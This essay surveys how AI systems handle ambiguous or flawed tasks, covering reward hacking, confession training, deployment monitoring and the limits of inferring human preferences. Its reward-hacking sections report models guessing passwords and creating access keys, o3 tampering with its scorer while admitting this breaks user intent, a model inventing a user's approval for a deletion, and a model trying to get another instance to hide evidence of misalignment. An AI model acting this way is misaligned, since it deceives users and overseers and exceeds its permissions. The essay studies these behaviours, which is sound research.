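The question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 data sets, including questions with false premises, missing context or unclear intent. The researchers made some by taking solvable maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model "abstains" if it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight or saying that the dose depends on it.

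In one study, 20 models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where it usually improves answers. Sometimes the reasoning expressed doubt, but the final answer sounded certain and included an invented fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

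The scoring used in training may explain part of this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I can't tell" both earn nothing, then even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

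These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The language model that classified the responses also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. More recent evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 invents missing inputs less often than previous models. But it abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

An ambiguous request can do more damage when the model acts on it without asking, as the data-science agents in *Ambig-DS* did. Suppose the support desk's manager says to "clear" 500 old tickets, and the model judges that there is a 70% chance this means closing them. If closing them by mistake would take ten hours to repair, guessing would lead to three hours of repair work on average, whereas a question would take the manager five minutes. The model should ask. But if it learned the job in a simulation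 where nobody answers questions, asking never earned a reward, while guessing earned one 70% of the time.

Anthropic found that a small fraction of the computer-use tasks in its own training opened on a login screen, but the prompt didn't give the password. Models could earn reward by guessing common credentials, such as "admin" and "admin123", and some created new access keys to get in. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens and no credentials. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously in about 20% of runs. The missing password was easy to notice, but the training had rewarded working around it. When Anthropic audited its computer-use environments, it found that about half either rewarded hacking or left a way to do it, and it removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them.

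### Models that know they are cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can know what the user intends and still act against it. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program and compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the answer instead of computing it, and disabled the mechanism that measured its running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

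Asking a model whether its solution is what the user wanted is an easy check, but it does not always work. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may treat some evaluations as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. If so, o3 may have answered sincerely on those tasks.

METR also tried to prevent the cheating by adding one of four instructions to a different task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. These results seem to conflict with the success of the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench*. One difference is that the strict prompt gave models a way to finish the task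 without passing, whereas METR's instructions left o3 with a hard problem and a score to maximise.

How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in every run on one task from another set, where o3 could read the scoring code. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one of these cases, a deletion required the user's explicit approval. The model understood this requirement and passed the check by making up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion.

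### Training models to confess

If ordinary rewards discourage reporting, developers can reward it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then wrote a second output, called a *confession*. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, so admitting to a hack can raise the confession's reward and never lowers the answer's. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this procedure in 25% of the training.

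In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels might fool a grader who did not check them. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This percentage is out of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

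OpenAI also trained the model against weak judges that could be fooled, for both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. The confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an accurate account with evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. The experiment was small, and OpenAI describes it as a proof of concept.

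Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not realised it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore help much more when a model notices a problem and hides it than when it never notices. In a confession, the model also compares its answer with the instructions, not with the goal behind them. If a support desk tells its assistant to close tickets within a day, the assistant can honestly have nothing to confess even if customers' problems remain unsolved.

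### Language models as critics of statistical models

A language model can also look for flaws in a statistical model, including a model of people's preferences. Predictive checks need a test statistic, and someone has to think of it. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, gave this job to GPT-4 Turbo and left the verdict to a statistical test:

1. The language model reads a description of the data and the code of the statistical model, and proposes test statistics as short programs.
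2. The system runs a predictive check with each statistic, and makes the threshold for the p-values stricter to allow for the number of statistics tried.
3. The language model explains each significant discrepancy in words, for a person or another language model to act on.

The stricter threshold matters because a language model can always suggest another criticism. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 0.05 for each, a correct model would fail at least one check 71% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Li and colleagues used, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.002 to count as a failure.

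One experiment compared CriticAL with a language model that read the data and predictions and wrote criticisms. In the simulated data, the level of radon in a house depended on the floor and on uranium in the ground, but the statistical model left out the floor. The data also contained two irrelevant variables, county and soil. A second language model often added every available variable to the statistical model when it acted on the unfiltered criticisms. CriticAL started with 20 criticisms and kept five. Four correctly identified the floor, and the fifth noted that the statistical model got the range of radon levels wrong but did not identify the cause.

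In a larger simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and the method detected more errors than checks of the mean and variance alone. Li and colleagues then used it on real data sets with human-written models. Revisions based on its criticisms beat the original models by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Many of the useful statistics compared subgroups, such as the spread of radon levels in basements and on first floors, where an overall average would hide the problem.

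At the support desk, such a critic might suggest counting forms, if the log records them. CriticAL's language model receives only a description of the data, and in one case it failed to detect that a model predicted negative values for a quantity that could not be negative.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues on faulty statistical programs also show how much a language model can find by reading alone. They separated errors that a competent programmer could spot in the code from errors that show up only in the data, such as a normal distribution fitted to data with many extreme values. Language models repaired almost all the errors visible in the code, whatever feedback they received. GPT-5.1 repaired the other errors in 33% of attempts when told only that the program might be wrong, and in 92% when given the results of statistical checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired them in 75% and 100% of attempts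 under the same two conditions, but in only 25% when told that all software tests had passed. Each percentage comes from only 12 attempts. On programs that language models had written themselves, repairs guided by the statistical checks also did significantly better than repairs guided by another language model's review.

### Whether a model that understands people needs an outside check

Some would argue that a sufficiently capable model needs no outside check because it already knows what people mean. Early reward hacking often came from ignorance. METR gives the example of a system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without knowing what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Modern language models can explain what a user wants and why a shortcut would be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) claims that users can give that model a "messy,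 multi-part task" and trust it to navigate ambiguity and check its own work. The strongest argument for relying on the model is that outside checks are themselves only proxies for what people want. A test suite or rating form covers only what its designer thought of, while a model with a broad understanding of people might notice that a test is wrong, as GPT-5 did when told to look.

One reply is that a model can know what someone wants without having a motive to tell them that their task is flawed. The o3 results show this, as do the models that worked around contradictory tests. Greater capability may widen the gap between what a model knows and what it does, since a better programmer can find more ways to satisfy a bad test. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding, where a model works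 on software with little supervision. A defender of the argument could answer that confession training supplies the motive, and OpenAI's results give this some support.

The other reply is that training shapes the report as well as the work. The judge that rewards honest confessions applies its own standard of accuracy. If the support desk's staff count every closed ticket as solved, a judge trained on their labels will reward a confession that does the same. Mythos 5.1 is another reason for caution, because Anthropic found that it graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. In interviews about its own welfare, it often said that it might be giving positive answers only because of its training. OpenAI's experiment shows that a weak judge does not always corrupt a confession, but OpenAI could tell only because it had a stronger evaluator for comparison.

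The more reliably a model reports flawed tasks, the more a user can conclude from its silence. Suppose 10% of tasks are flawed, and the model never raises a false alarm. If it reports 80% of the flawed tasks, a task it accepts without comment has about a 2% chance of being flawed. If training has led it to report only 10% of them, the chance is about 9%, barely below the original 10%. The model could understand the tasks equally well in both cases. Measuring how often a model reports flaws requires giving it tasks with known flaws, as *ImpossibleBench* does, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of flaw.

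Even that measurement may mislead if the model recognises the test. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR therefore warns that if future models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to evade detection. It believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

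## Monitoring a deployed system without outcome labels

Tests before release cover only the tasks someone chose to include, so operators also monitor systems in use. They must often do this without *outcome labels*, which record whether each decision turned out well. According to Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), labels may take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer lending. At the support desk they never arrive, because nobody asks customers whether their problems were solved.

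The desk can still watch several other signals. The blind spots in this table follow Solozobov's survey of monitoring methods.

| Signal | Example at the support desk | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Topics and wording of tickets | The same tickets now need different answers |
| Scores | Reward for each reply | Scores hold steady but no longer track results |
| Confidence | Probability the assistant gives its chosen reply | Confident mistakes |
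| Disagreement | How often two assistants choose different replies | Both get worse in the same way |
| Actions | Share of tickets closed or passed to staff | Slow change within the usual range |

The desk also needs a rule for when a change is large enough for an alarm. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if the desk repeats it after every ticket, because each repetition could raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a 10% error rate. That rate held when they ran the test once, but quickly rose when they ran it continuously.

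### Betting that something has changed

A *conformal test martingale* avoids this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it to decide when to retrain a model. It could work as follows at the support desk.

1. Score how unusual each new ticket is, for example by its distance from the most similar ticket in the training data.
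2. Convert the score into a p-value by ranking it. If 29 of the 999 earlier tickets are more unusual than the new one, p is about 0.03. A random number breaks ties.
3. Start with a wealth of 1, and multiply it after each ticket by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). The bettor chooses ε before seeing p: −1 is a bet on small p-values, +1 a bet on large ones, and 0 no bet.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 100.

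If nothing has changed, every order of the tickets is equally likely, so a new ticket is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The multiplier averages 1 for any value of ε, so the bet is fair. Fair bets cannot raise average wealth, so a bettor who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 has an average final wealth of at most 1. The chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the desk checks the wealth.

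Suppose a new product brings unfamiliar tickets with p-values around 0.05. A bettor with ε = −1 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 with each ticket and passes 100 after 13 tickets. Since nobody knows in advance which way the p-values will move, Vovk and colleagues divide the initial wealth equally among the three values of ε and keep moving a little of it between them. This delays the alarm to about the 16th ticket.

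The method detects a change more slowly if it comes late. While nothing changes, the average wealth stays at 1 only because a few very lucky runs offset the typical run, in which wealth shrinks. A bettor who always chose ε = −1 would typically have about a hundredth of the initial wealth left after 100 tickets, and would have to win it back before raising an alarm. One remedy, called CUSUM, compares the current wealth with its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur. With a threshold of 100, the average wait for one is at least 100 tickets.

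Vovk and colleagues tested several martingale monitors on wine data. They trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red wines, for which the predictions were much worse. With a threshold of 100, a martingale based on the prediction errors of a random forest, a common type of model, raised an alarm after a median of 70 red wines. One based only on the distance between wines took a median of 29. This second monitor needed no quality ratings, but it would have raised the same alarm if the predictions had remained accurate.

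### Alarms for harmful changes only

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. Their method raises an alarm when a lower bound on a model's average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times, so continuous checking doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. In one experiment, they fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and set the tolerance to 10 percentage points. The only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digits to a different position, although this was arguably the mildest to a human eye. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that detection gets faster as the harm grows.

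*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the betting method to the same purpose. When the inputs change, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones and calculates the p-values from the weighted cases. If a hospital starts to see younger patients, for example, WATCH compares them mainly with earlier young patients. The wealth should then grow only if the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work, or if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A second martingale, calculated from the inputs alone, helps to distinguish these two causes.

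The researchers introduced harmful changes into three data sets and counted the cases before each alarm, with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%.

| Data | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The difference arises partly because WATCH can react to any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, even if the error rate stays the same, while the older method reacts only to a demonstrated increase in errors.

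Both methods need outcome labels, even if they arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model, trained on older labelled data to predict where the main model makes large errors. A monitor then tracks how many new cases the second model flags. In a test on US census data, the main models learned to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and then ran on other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shift began at case 3,300, and the alarm came on average at case 3,727.

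The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model does not start flagging more cases that are fine. Without labels, nobody can check this in operation. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that assumptions of this kind are hard to validate. They use a small number of true labels to correct a larger number of machine-made ones.

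*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that when new inputs have no labels, nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on them without assuming something about how the data changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa. The pictures are the same as before, so a monitor that receives only pictures cannot detect the change. More pictures would not help, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about unlabelled data in general.

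Using data on 1.37 million loans, Solozobov altered the relation between applications and repayments but left the applications unchanged. The readings of his four monitors did not change in any period. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the repayments, but it shows that a lender's dashboard can look normal after such a change.

### Steady readings from a wrong objective

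Suppose the support desk's assistant keeps closing 920 of every 1,000 tickets within a day, but 300 of those 920 are closed without solving the problem. Suppose also that the kinds of ticket never change. The inputs, rewards, confidence and closure rate all match their baselines, so the betting monitor will probably never raise an alarm.

Labels would not help if the desk recorded the wrong outcome. If it counts a ticket as a success when it closes within a day, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas would measure an error rate of 8% both at launch and now. These monitors compare the system with its own past, so they don't detect an objective that was already wrong at launch.

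The monitor can also report an improvement as harmful. Suppose the desk switches to the slower assistant described earlier, which closes only 800 tickets in time but solves more problems. Measured by closures, the error rate rises from 8% to 20%. With a tolerance of five percentage points and enough tickets, the monitor would report a harmful change, and a manager who trusted it would bring back the worse assistant.

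Other alarms are unrelated to the objective. If a seasonal sale brings many questions about delivery dates, a monitor of ticket topics would raise an alarm even if the assistant answers them well. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

### When the system changes its own inputs

A deployed system can also cause the drift. Suppose 600 of the desk's 1,000 monthly tickets are easy and 400 are hard. The assistant closes 570 of the easy tickets but solves only 520, and it closes 350 of the hard ones but solves only 100. After a few bad experiences, half of the customers with hard problems stop writing. The assistant still handles each kind of ticket exactly as before.

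| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets received | 1,000 | 800 |
| Closed within a day | 920 (92%) | 745 (93%) |
| Problems solved | 620 (62%) | 570 (71%) |

There are still 1,000 customers with problems, but the share who get a solution has fallen from 62% to 57%. The monitored percentages have all improved, however, so the data now seem to support rewarding closures. Even a survey of everyone who wrote in would show progress.

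A monitor that tests only for harmful changes would classify this drift as harmless. An input monitor might detect that hard tickets have fallen from 40% to 25% of the total, unless the change is gradual and the desk resets the baseline whenever it retrains the assistant. Even without a reset, new data gradually join the data that later inputs are compared with. In one of the wine tests, the wealth stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines because red wine no longer counted as unusual.

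Feedback can also undermine the guarantee against false alarms. In a correction to their paper, Prinster and colleagues added a condition to their main theorem: each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. They say this does not affect their experiments. But the order could matter at the support desk, where customers may react more strongly to last week's replies than to last year's.

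The desk could look for a feedback loop by permanently assigning a random tenth of its customers to human staff. If customers served by the assistant write less often over time and the others don't, the assistant is the likely cause. The desk would still have to find out why, since customers also stop writing when their problems have been solved.

### When features that coincided come apart

Some drift is directly relevant to the objective. Suppose the desk's staff labelled old tickets as good or bad outcomes, and the assistant learned its reward from those labels. At the time, customers could reopen a ticket with one click, so the good tickets had stayed closed and the customer had not written again about the same problem. The desk then removes the button, and an unhappy customer has to open a new ticket. The old ticket now stays closed even though the customer has written again. The labels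 fit a reward for either feature, so we cannot tell from them which one the staff cared about. Goal misgeneralisation can arise from the same kind of ambiguity.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of change *model splintering*. He describes a model by its features, the situations it can distinguish, and the probabilities it gives them. A model splinters when the system needs a finer one that divides a single old situation into several. The desk's old model had one situation, "finished". The new model needs two, depending on whether the customer has written again, and the old reward does not determine how much each is worth. To detect this, a system would compare its old and new models and look for situations that have split and matter to the reward. Even without drift, a system can splinter its own model by learning to make finer distinctions.

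Armstrong gives the example of trying to limit an AI system's power by limiting changes in how well it could achieve various goals. This measure is a good guide to the system's power in typical situations but not in unusual ones, where holding it steady no longer limits the power.

An earlier proposal, *inductive ambiguity identification*, would have the system keep several interpretations of its training data and ask a person when those interpretations conflict. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes it among eight research areas. A later MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), relates it to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know".

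In the simplest case, the system has a list of N candidate objectives, one of which is right. It acts when all the remaining candidates give the same verdict and asks a person when they differ. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the system needs at most N − 1 questions. Choosing between the desk's two readings takes only one question, about a closed ticket whose customer has written again. But if the objective could depend on any combination of 20 features, there are about a million candidates and the limit is little help. The list may also omit the right objective. People's answers reveal this if they eliminate every candidate, but the system never asks about cases where all the candidates give the same wrong verdict.

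Monitors built for a related purpose provide some evidence of how well such detection works. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample many versions of a classifier that are all plausible given its training data. Their monitor raises an alarm when the largest disagreement between a sampled version and the average prediction is unusually high. On medical records and images, they report few false alarms for harmless shifts and a detection rate competitive with other methods. However, the samples differed only in the network's last layer and mostly agreed, so the researchers had to add randomness. If the earlier layers had kept only one of two coinciding features, no sample could have represented the other.

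Amoukou and colleagues tested their monitor on a case in which two features that usually occur together stopped doing so. Most of the blond people in a large collection of celebrity photos are women, and a classifier trained on the photos did badly on blond men. When the researchers began showing the classifier many more blond men, the monitor's readings stayed fairly close to those of a version given the true errors. But the monitor's second model had learned to predict errors from labelled photos of the same kind, so its training data may already have included the classifier's failures on blond men. A deployed system would have no such labels the first time two correlated features separated.

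Both proposals also require the data to include the relevant features. The original support desk's log doesn't record when customers give up, so the system would not detect any features diverging, and nothing would prompt it to ask.

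## What a system cannot learn from its own data

The support desk's log doesn't record when customers give up, and no analysis of the log can make up for that. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to every possible log. Suppose one hypothesis is that all 920 customers whose tickets closed in time were satisfied, and the other is that 300 of them gave up. Any check computes its result from the log, whether it is a p-value, a betting monitor or a language model, so if the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, they also give the same probability to every possible result of the check. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the 300 failures only 5% of the time. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because the log leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged.

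Two hypotheses that would otherwise make different predictions can fit the same data if a quantity is unknown. For example, customers who gave up might behave differently later. Suppose 30% of satisfied customers write again within a year about another problem, but only 20% of those who gave up do. If 300 of the 920 customers gave up, 246 of the 920 write again, or 26.7%. A desk that knew the rate for satisfied customers was 30% could notice the shortfall. If it doesn't know that rate, the same log also fits a desk with 920 satisfied customers, 26.7% of whom write again.

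### One behaviour, many motives

A system that infers an objective from people's behaviour doesn't know how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a *planner*. A planner takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together, not either one separately.

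Suppose Maya, who works at the support desk, can either close a ticket or ask the customer another question, and she always asks. Each row of this table explains her behaviour perfectly.

| How Maya chooses | Reward for asking | Reward for closing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Asks |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Asks |
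| Asks whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Asks |

Any behaviour, however complicated, can be explained as perfect optimisation of a reward that is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. If the sign of that reward is reversed, the same behaviour is perfect anti-optimisation. A planner that ignores its reward could produce the behaviour under any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

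The choice of explanation matters when a system acts on Maya's behalf. If the system maximises the reward in the top row, it will ask more questions. If it maximises the one in the middle row, it will close every ticket. If it maximises the one in the bottom row, it will have no reason to do either. Watching Maya for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

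They also use an earlier theorem to show how much a system can lose through this ignorance. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a wrong choice between asking and closing loses at most 2. When one action is worth 1 and the other −1, a system that chooses by coin toss loses 1 on average, whichever action is better. Any other rule loses more on average in one of the two cases. In general, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

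### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would select the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Maya's behaviour has 10,000 lines. A planner and reward that together explain her behaviour can't be much shorter, because adding a line or so to run the planner on the reward would produce such a program. Each of the three explanations in the table can be written with those 10,000 lines plus a few more, for example to give a reward of 1 to whatever the program does. All three are therefore within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation.

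Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the reversed planner treats a reward as the original planner would treat its negative. The two reversals add only two minus signs to the program, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as "take the highest" or "reverse the sign" are short. Somebody could design a language that expresses the true explanation of Maya as a single symbol, but only if they already knew the explanation. Simplicity still doesn't identify the true explanation if it takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the table, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and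 another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the three in the table. They argue that it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the true explanation were among the simplest, simplicity couldn't single it out, because its reversal would also be among the simplest.

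### What behaviour reveals if the planner is known

In practice, developers choose a planner in advance, usually the noisily rational model. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that inverse reinforcement learning may be feasible if the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the chosen planner. The paper suggests that researchers should probably give up on the method if a slight error in the planner can ruin the result.

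*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, when the noisily rational model is correct, unlimited observation of a person in an environment reveals how their reward ranks every policy there, but not the reward itself. Suppose Maya can either send a guide that solves the problem half the time or close the ticket, which is worth 0 to her. If a solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one −1, sending the guide is worth 0 on average. It is also worth 0 if the signs are reversed and she prefers the problem unsolved. Since her two options have equal value under either reward, the model predicts in both cases that she sends the guide half the time.

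This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the desk improves the guide so that it solves 90% of problems, the guide is worth 0.8 under one reward and −0.8 under the other. A system that had learned the wrong reward would stop sending the guide when it became useful. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models of human behaviour can guarantee a good result after such a change, however small.

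They then ask which errors in the model of the person are harmless. In their positive theorem, the system assumes noisy rationality, but the person may choose in some other way. With unlimited data, the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true one, provided that the person

- takes every available action at least occasionally, and
- takes the best action more often than any other (or the best actions equally often, if several tie).

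The proof uses the fact that the noisily rational model assigns higher values to actions the person takes more often, so the most frequent action in each situation gets the highest inferred value. If that action is the best one, a system that maximises the inferred reward will choose it too.

The system can still rank the other actions incorrectly. Suppose asking is worth 2 to Maya, a refund 1 and closing 0, but she asks 60% of the time, closes 30% and refunds only 10% because the refund form is tedious. With β = 1, the system infers that asking is worth 1.8 more than a refund, which puts those two in the right order. But it also infers that closing is worth 1.1 more than a refund, when Maya values closing less. If it later can't ask a question, it will close the ticket when it should give a refund. The system is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if its noisily rational model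 is wrong about nothing except β. Skalse and Abate find that if a system instead assumes perfect rationality, no error in that assumption is safe.

They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rewards. They prove that if the system is even slightly wrong about the effects of actions, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

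Suppose the guide solves 51% of problems, but the system's estimate is 50%. If a solved problem is worth 1 to Maya and an unsolved one −1, the guide is worth 0.02 on average. The system could explain her choices equally well with a reward that reverses her values, giving −10 for a solved problem and 10.04 for an unsolved one, because this also averages 0.02 at 50%. At the real rate of 51%, however, this reward makes the guide worth −0.18, so the system would conclude that Maya should close the ticket.

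This is a worst case, and a sensible developer would rule out such a strange reward. Suppose the system also knows that Maya values a solved problem equally however she solves it, and it observes her choosing whether to phone customers, where phoning solves 80% of problems. A call is worth 0.6 under her true reward and about −6 under the strange one, so her choices would distinguish the two rewards. The two kinds of choice are just enough to determine the two unknown values. A third kind would over-identify the reward, which could also expose the system's error about the guide. All of this depends on the added assumption about how Maya values solved problems. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that their negative results might not hold if the possible rewards are restricted.

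Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. With β = 1, Maya would choose asking over closing 50.25% of the time if asking were worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if it were worth 0.01 less. A slight bias in how the system models her choices could therefore reverse the preference it infers. Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. The mistake would matter little to Maya, because the two actions are worth almost the same to her. However, ruling out small rewards doesn't fully solve the problem, because large values in a reward can cancel out and leave behaviour dependent on a small remainder.

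### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Worst-case theorems don't show how often a system would go wrong in practice. Steinhardt and Evans describe a mechanism that could make such errors common. Suppose a person spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if a slight error about the person's schedule makes it mispredict two days, it scores only 98%. Training for predictive accuracy would then favour the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

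A student preparing for an exam chooses topics with that goal in mind, so a model that accounts for the goal should predict those choices better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they suggest that long-term goals may affect few of a person's recorded actions. They compare this to language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models that didn't use this structure predicted the next word better than models that did. The structure improved predictions only in uncommon cases.

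In another example, a simulated person, Alice, has nine days to complete a tedious task. Working on it lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward that the system must infer, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice does it on the last possible day.

People who care about a task can behave this way if they give too much weight to immediate effort. *Hyperbolic discounting* is a standard model of this. Suppose Alice values the effort of working at −1 and the reward for finishing, which arrives the day after she works, at 2.4. She divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, while working tomorrow appears to be worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. She postpones the task, and the next day she makes the same calculation and postpones it again. On the last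 day, the alternative is never to do it, which is worth 0, so she works.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice, who put off a task for days before doing it. The first model assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. By day six, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort it required. Once she did the task, the model fitted the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

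Skalse and Abate's positive theorem does not cover Alice, because her best action is to start at once and she usually waits. More data could expose this particular error. If she completed 40 tasks, each on its last day, a predictive check on the completion day would reject the hypothesis that she was merely erratic. The check would show that the model was wrong, but somebody would still have to think of hyperbolic discounting and add it to the model.

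Steinhardt and Evans give another example, in which even unlimited data might not be enough to determine what a person values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it. Both theories predict that he smokes in a very wide range of situations. People choose between them using what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write this knowledge down as assumptions in a model.

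### Accuracy on new data without labels

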